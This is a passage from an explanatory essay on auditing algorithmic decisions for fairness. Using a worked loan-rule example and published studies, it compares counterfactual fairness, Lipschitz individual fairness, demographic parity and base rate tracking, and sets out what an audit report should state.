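Russell and colleagues drew the graph for the same tool very differently. Both of their models have arrows from race to prior offences and to the COMPAS score, which would generally make the counterfactual effect of race non-zero. If heavier policing leads to more recorded offences for Black defendants, the arrow from race to prior offences belongs in the graph. Rho and colleagues' method can combine results from several graphs, but here they used only one, so their ranges don't reflect this disagreement. They acknowledge that another discovery algorithm might produce a different graph, and that comparing Hispanic defendants with everyone else would give entirely different results.

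#### Age, and what the 95% covers

The results for age depend on which effect the auditor chooses. The direct effect of being over 30 was between −0.235 and 0.001, which Rho and colleagues summarise as negative. But for defendants under 30 with more than two prior offences, the full counterfactual effect of being over 30 was positive, between 0.029 and 0.367 for a misdemeanour and between 0.012 and 0.254 for a felony. For those with fewer prior offences, the calculation did not produce a stable answer.

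Each of these ranges covers only the middle 95% of the sampled models, so it can exclude models that fit the data. In the loan example, the income rule's share of changed decisions is 1/2 + 2r. If an analyst considered every value of r from 0 to 1/4 equally likely, the middle 95% of shares would run from 0.51 to 0.99. That range excludes models 1 and 2, although both fit the data perfectly, and more data would not make it include them. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst-case bounds.

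### How to report a range

An auditor who reports a range should state the quantity it measures, the people it covers, and the assumptions behind it. For the income rule, the auditor could write: "If nothing affects both group membership and the other causes of income, between 50% and 100% of applicants would get a different decision in the other group." The auditor should also say whether the range covers every model that fits or only the middle 95% of a sample.

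Sampling error needs separate treatment. With 400 people in each group and approval rates of 25% and 75%, the 95% interval for the gap between the rates runs from 44 to 56 percentage points, so a cautious auditor would lower the bottom of the range from 50% to 44%. With four people in each group, as in the loan table, the interval includes zero. More data would shrink the sampling error, but the range from 50% to 100% would remain.

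A range supports a finding of fairness only if all of it lies within the tolerance, as it does for the one Adult group that passed. Containing zero is not enough. For women with few prior offences and a felony charge, the range of −0.063 to 0.310 is compatible with no effect, but also with a 31-percentage-point increase in the chance of a high score. If the quantity is a share of changed decisions, the range can't go below zero, and a lower end of zero means only that the data don't prove any decision would change.

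Wide ranges may not help a lender choose between rules. The two loan rules have ranges of 1/2 to 1 and 0 to 1, which overlap, and some models that fit the table do make the skill rule worse. Suppose applicants 5, 6, 7 and 8 would have earned 52, 44, 62 and 56 thousand in group 1, and the members of group 1 would have earned the corresponding group 0 incomes. Switching each applicant's group would then change half of the decisions under the income rule and all of them under the skill rule.

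Reporting only model 1's result would hide this problem. A wide range can still settle some questions. If A is unconfounded and the lender will tolerate changes to at most 10% of decisions, the income rule fails under every model, so rejecting it doesn't require choosing between models 1 and 2.

For other questions, the range shows which assumption to investigate. If nobody would lose an approval by moving to group 1, r is zero and the income rule changes exactly half of all decisions. This assumption is much weaker than model 1 because it allows people to gain different amounts or change ranks. Evidence about whether employers penalise some people for belonging to group 1 could support or undermine the assumption.

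## Interpreting tests that disagree, with each other and with group criteria

An auditor who ran the main tests on the two loan rules would get the results below. The counterfactual test uses model 1, in which members of group 1 earn 10 thousand more than equally skilled members of group 0.

| Test | What it holds fixed | Income rule | Skill rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score, distance by income | income, roughly | 1.00 | 0.50 |
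| Attribute flip | income | 0 of 8 decisions change | 3 of 8 decisions change |
| Consistency score, distance by adjusted income | skill, roughly | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Counterfactual test, model 1 | skill | 4 of 8 decisions change | 0 of 8 decisions change |
| Approval rates, group 1 and group 0 | nothing | 3/4 and 1/4 | 2/4 and 2/4 |

The income rule does better when the test holds income fixed, and the skill rule does better when the test holds skill fixed. Each rule uses only one of these quantities, so it treats people with the same value of that quantity the same way.

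These results are compatible. Under the income rule, the lender can truthfully tell applicant 6, who earns 47 thousand, that it would also refuse a member of group 1 with the same income. If model 1 is right, applicant 6 can truthfully reply that they would have earned 57 thousand in group 1 and got the loan.

Some of the differences come from where the cut-offs happen to fall, which has nothing to do with fairness. The skill rule scores only 0.75 when distance is measured by adjusted income, because applicants 2 and 7, with adjusted incomes of 46 and 43, are close together but on opposite sides of its cut-off. The income rule scores 1.00 when distance is measured by income, because its cut-off falls in a wider gap, between 47 and 52.

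Approval rates agree with the skill-based tests here because the two groups have almost the same spread of adjusted incomes. With a cut-off of 53 instead of 45, the skill rule would approve only applicant 5. No decision would change under model 1, but the approval rates would be 0/4 and 1/4.

### When similar treatment produces similar approval rates

Dwork and colleagues showed that when a rule satisfies the Lipschitz condition, how far approval rates can differ between two groups depends on the earthmover distance between them. If you picture each group as a pile of earth spread along a line of incomes, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance you would have to move the earth to turn one pile into the other.

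In the loan table, the way to do this with the least movement is to match applicants by income rank, as whole-group matching did. This moves them by 8.75 thousand on average. Dividing by 40, as in the earlier metric, gives an earthmover distance of 0.22.

The theorem limits the gap in approval rates to at most this distance. The condition limits the difference in approval chances within each matched pair to the distance between the two people, and averaging over the pairs gives the limit for the groups. If no two people are more than 1 apart, some rule produces a gap equal to the limit. The earlier lottery does this, with average approval chances of 0.59 in group 1 and 0.37 in group 0.

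An auditor can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer a violation from a large approval gap. The income rule's gap is 0.5, so the rule must violate the condition for at least one pair. But a small gap doesn't show that a rule satisfies the condition. The skill rule has no gap, yet its worst violation on the same metric is 40 times what the condition allows.

With adjusted incomes, the earthmover distance falls to 1.25/40, or about 0.03. Under the adjusted metric, any rule that satisfies the condition therefore produces nearly equal approval rates, while the plain metric allows a gap of 22 percentage points.

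#### Groups that are far apart

Dwork and colleagues also consider groups that differ greatly. In their example, a protected group makes up 10% of the population, and the metric sorts everyone into two very different clusters, roughly by credit score. The low-score cluster contains nine-tenths of the protected group but only a tenth of everyone else. The Lipschitz condition lets a company treat the clusters differently, so a hostile company could drive away most of the protected group, and keep most of its other customers, by sending the low-score cluster an offensive advertisement.

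Requiring equal rates as well as the Lipschitz condition would prevent this, but the company would then have to treat almost everyone the same. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest requiring equal rates and keeping the condition within each group, but relaxing it between groups. For example, the lender could add 0.22 to every group 0 applicant's chance in the lottery. This would make the groups' average chances equal and leave differences within each group unchanged. But applicant 5, who earns 53, would have a 0.79 chance of approval, compared with 0.55 for applicant 3, who earns 52. Dwork and colleagues' procedure is designed to keep such differences small on average.

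### Comparing groups by their base rates

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, argues that the principle of treating like cases alike works better for groups than for individuals. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the trait the model predicts, such as repaying a loan. Base rate tracking requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates.

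This requirement means that average scores differ between groups by exactly as much as base rates do. The upper limit on the difference is the Lipschitz condition, applied to groups instead of people. The lower limit prevents a model from treating groups with different base rates as if they were the same. Nobody has to design a similarity metric, because the base rates measure how similar the groups are.

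The Lipschitz condition and base rate tracking can disagree. With the invented repayment rates from the earlier section on missing outcomes, 87.5% of group 1 and 75% of group 0 would repay, a difference of 0.125. If the lender used the lottery's probabilities as predictions of repayment, the groups' average scores would differ by 0.22, so the lottery would fail base rate tracking even though it satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every pair of applicants.

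Base rate tracking can also miss mistreatment within a group. If the lender swapped the scores of applicants 5 and 8, who are both in group 0, the group averages would stay the same. Eva concedes this, but replies that the Lipschitz condition detects the swap only with a good metric, and that other group criteria, such as equal error rates, would detect many such swaps. This defence is reasonable for an audit of a whole system, but it doesn't help applicant 5, because one swap would barely affect the error rates in a large table. Calculating base rates also requires repayment outcomes for refused applicants, which lenders don't have.

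### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

Counterfactual fairness is defined for individuals, but Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that it amounts to demographic parity, a group criterion, and prove a result in each direction between the two.

They show that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity if the background factors are independent of the protected attribute. As with the bounds in the previous section, unequal approval rates under this assumption prove that some decisions depend on group membership. A counterfactually fair predictor makes no such decisions, so its approval rates must be equal. For example, if skill has the same distribution in both groups, the skill rule approves equal shares of each.

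Conversely, they show how to turn any predictor that satisfies demographic parity into a counterfactually fair one. They prove this by building a causal model in which the prediction itself is the background factor. For example, the lender from the first section that approves applicants 1, 2, 7 and 8 approves half of each group. We can treat approval as a trait that is equally common in both groups and doesn't change when someone's group changes. In that model, every applicant would get the same decision in the other group.

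But this model doesn't describe how the applicants came to earn their incomes, and the lender still refuses applicant 5 and approves applicant 8, who earns 17 thousand less. Rosenblatt and Witter's result applies to someone who is free to choose the causal model, and they acknowledge that a predictor with equal rates can fail the counterfactual test once that model is fixed.

#### Silva's reply

Silva objects that the proof treats a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. His counterexample is a score that measures how many standard deviations a person's income is above or below their group's average. This score has the same distribution in both groups, so any cut-off gives equal approval rates. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between a person's actual income and the income they would have had in the other group, which can't be determined from the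 data.

In the population used earlier, the two groups have average incomes of 45 and 55 thousand, both with a standard deviation of 8 thousand. The skill rule approves everyone at or above their group's average. Applicant 5, in group 0, earns 53 thousand, one standard deviation above that group's average of 45 thousand, so the rule approves them.

| Correlation between a person's two incomes | Applicant 5's chance of approval in group 1 | Approval rate in each group |
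|---|---|---|
| 1 (model 1) | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 50% |
| −1 (model 2) | 0% | 50% |

The skill rule satisfies demographic parity in all three cases but is counterfactually fair only in the first.

Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest case, but points out that this doesn't hold for every causal graph. If region explains the whole income gap between the loan groups, the income rule is counterfactually fair, because changing someone's group wouldn't change their income. The rule still approves 3/4 of one group and 1/4 of the other.

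Path-specific standards can also allow unequal rates. Suppose a lender accepts the 6 thousand of the gap that comes from occupation and subtracts only the 4 thousand that comes from unequal pay. It would then approve 2/4 of group 1 and 1/4 of group 0 at a cut-off of 50.

Silva has the better argument for anyone testing a real lender, since an auditor can't invent a causal model to suit the decisions. But *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still criticises counterfactual fairness on the basis that it is equivalent to demographic parity, citing *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*.

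#### Other group criteria

Demographic parity isn't the only group criterion that can match counterfactual fairness. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, show that the match depends on why the protected attribute and the recorded outcome are related:

| Source of the relationship | Example | Matching group criterion |
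|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Police bias affects which crimes lead to prosecution | Demographic parity |
| Selection based on the outcome | Sick people and wealthier people are more likely to have a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection based on the features | A bank has records only for people who chose to become customers | Calibration |

Calibration here means that people who receive the same prediction have the same rate of the actual outcome in each group.

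These matches require that changing someone's protected attribute would not change their true outcome. If group 1's extra income helps its members repay loans, that assumption fails and none of the three matches applies. Anthis and Veitch also assume that no causal effects exactly cancel, but the skill rule is fair under model 1 because its adjustment cancels the effect of group membership on income.

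### Equal rates among people with the same background

In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) establish a narrower link, showing that under their assumptions counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people with the same value of a background variable, such as ability. In the loan example, that variable is skill. Under model 1, the income rule fails this parity condition at a skill of 47, because it refuses people with that skill in group 0 and approves them in group 1.

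They assume that the background variable is independent of the protected attribute and that an analyst can recover it exactly from a person's row. Their definition of the counterfactual is also unusual, because the analyst draws new rows from people with the same ability, for both the actual group and the other group, rather than keeping the person's own luck, such as a distracting neighbour who affected their homework. The test therefore compares two groups of equally able people, which explains the link to demographic parity but makes the result less specific to one person.

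Their simulation shows why overall parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness. They created a feature that rises with ability in one group and falls with it in the other, much like model 2. A method that enforced only overall parity removed the gap between the groups but left a quarter of the original model's counterfactual unfairness. Their own method removed both the gap and the counterfactual unfairness.

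On real law school data, the results depended heavily on the method used to estimate ability. The table shows the unfairness that remained after each correction, as a multiple of the original model's unfairness.

| How ability was estimated | Method | Counterfactual unfairness | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Overall parity | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| Causal model | Parity at each ability level | 0.009 | 0.002 |
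| Autoencoder | Overall parity | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder | Parity at each ability level | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Enforcing overall parity reduced counterfactual unfairness by 91% with one estimate of ability and multiplied it by almost 17 with the other. If ability were independent of race, parity at every ability level would also produce overall parity. The remaining gap of 0.77 suggests that the autoencoder's estimate of ability still contained information about race.

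### A counterexample from images

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, found that counterfactual fairness and group fairness can disagree when classifiers are tested on photographs of faces. They used an image editor to change the apparent sex of the person in each photo, then checked whether a classifier's prediction changed. Their study doesn't use tabular data, but the cause they identify for the disagreement can also occur there.

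Training a blond-hair classifier on pairs of original and edited photos reduced the share of predictions that changed between the two from 10.3% to 2.5%. But the equalized odds gap, the largest difference in prediction rates between men and women with the same true hair colour, rose from 47 to 51 percentage points.

Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which correlates with sex but was meant to stay the same in the edits. A classifier can ignore the edited features and rely more on hair length. When they edited hair length instead, 20% of the trained classifier's predictions changed, compared with 15% for an ordinary classifier. A training method that also discouraged reliance on such features reduced the equalized odds gap to 13 points, and 4.4% of predictions changed when apparent sex changed.

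They contrast this with earlier studies of tabular data, in which counterfactual fairness did lead to group fairness. They suggest that recorded sex or race usually isn't caused by any other variable in the table. That is often true, but region in the loan example, like hair length, is associated with group membership without being an effect of it. It can leave a large gap in approval rates even when the classifier passes the counterfactual test.

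### Whether the conflict is really about moral assumptions

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two conflict mainly because people apply them with different assumptions about why groups differ. He describes a bank whose records show that men repay loans more often than women. Perhaps bank clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If the bank considers these causes unjust, it can adjust women's records before measuring similarity, or it can require equal approval rates. If it thinks the difference reflects personal choices, it can compare unadjusted records or require calibration.

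Each view therefore has an individual version and a group version, which explains most of the loan results. Someone who thinks group 1 earned its higher incomes fairly will measure similarity by income and prefer the income rule. Someone who thinks the pay gap is unjust will use adjusted income, and the skill rule will do better on both the individual tests and the approval rates. The two consistency scores rank the rules in opposite orders even though both are individual measures.

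Benítez-Peña and colleagues argue that individual and group standards of fairness are often mathematically incompatible. If a model's scores differ between groups, equalising them requires treating some people with the same score differently because of their group. Binns can answer that these people were not really similar, since the same score was harder to achieve in one group.

That answer is much less convincing when a disadvantage affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose everyone agrees that the pay gap is unjust, but employers underpay half of group 0 by 20 thousand and the other half not at all. The average underpayment is still 10 thousand, so the lender adopts the skill rule. If applicant 6 was paid fairly, their skill is 47, lower than applicant 3's 52, yet the rule approves applicant 6 and refuses applicant 3. Applicant 3 can object to this without disputing that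 the pay gap is unjust.

Binns is right that an auditor should ask why the groups differ before choosing a measure. But even if people agree on why they differ, the conflict remains unless the adjustment is also right for each person, and an average can't show that. Binns also notes that models with individual fairness constraints still generalise, because they give the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Someone who wants a decision based on their particular circumstances may need a human to consider information that isn't in the data.

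### What an audit report should state

A reader needs enough information to tell whether a different, equally reasonable test would have led to a different conclusion. Here is what a report on the loan rules might include:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Would applicants have received the same decision in the other group? |
| Comparison | Each applicant and a counterfactual row in which both group and income change. This is not an attribute flip. |
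| Causal model | Income = skill + 10A, with nothing affecting both group and skill |
| Who chose it | The auditor, using a pay survey, before seeing the lender's decisions |
| Coverage | All eight applicants; none of the people who decided not to apply |
| Result | 4 of 8 decisions change under the income rule, and 0 of 8 under the skill rule |
| Range | 50% to 100% of decisions for the income rule, and 0% to 100% for the skill rule, if people may change rank between groups |

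For a similarity test, the report should give the metric, including the columns, their weights and the number of neighbours, instead of the causal model.

The report should name whoever chose the metric or model because that choice can determine the result. In *Implementing Causal Perception* (2026), Álvarez simulated two loan officers who used the German credit data but whose causal models differed by a single arrow. The gap in approval rates was 59 percentage points under one officer and 17 under the other, and the two disagreed about 21.7% of applicants. Álvarez argues against merging such models because that would hide a real disagreement about how the world works. Binns also asks whether the organisation making the decisions has any right to settle these assumptions by itself.

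Coverage matters because tests often leave people out. Jung and colleagues generated 720 edited pairs from one set of photos and 632 from another, but human reviewers accepted only 230 and 144, respectively. Their counterfactual results therefore describe only the faces that the software could edit convincingly. In tabular data, a test may leave out people who have no close match or for whom a generator produced an impossible row. An auditor should report how many people in each group were left out, and whether the person who complained was one of them.

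Finally, the report should separate conclusions that depend on the chosen assumptions from those that don't, as the table does for the loan rules.

| Conclusion | Model 1 | Model 2 | Region explains the whole pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill rule uses group membership directly, and the income rule does not | true | true | true |
| Only the income rule approves the two groups at different rates | true | true | true |
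| Some decisions under the income rule depend on group membership | true | true | false |
| No decision under the skill rule depends on group membership | true | false | false |

The auditor needs no causal assumption to report whether a rule uses group membership directly or how often it approves each group. To say that the income rule's decisions depend on group membership, the auditor must rule out region as the explanation for the pay gap. To call the skill rule counterfactually fair, the auditor must also defend the assumption that people would keep roughly the same rank in the other group.
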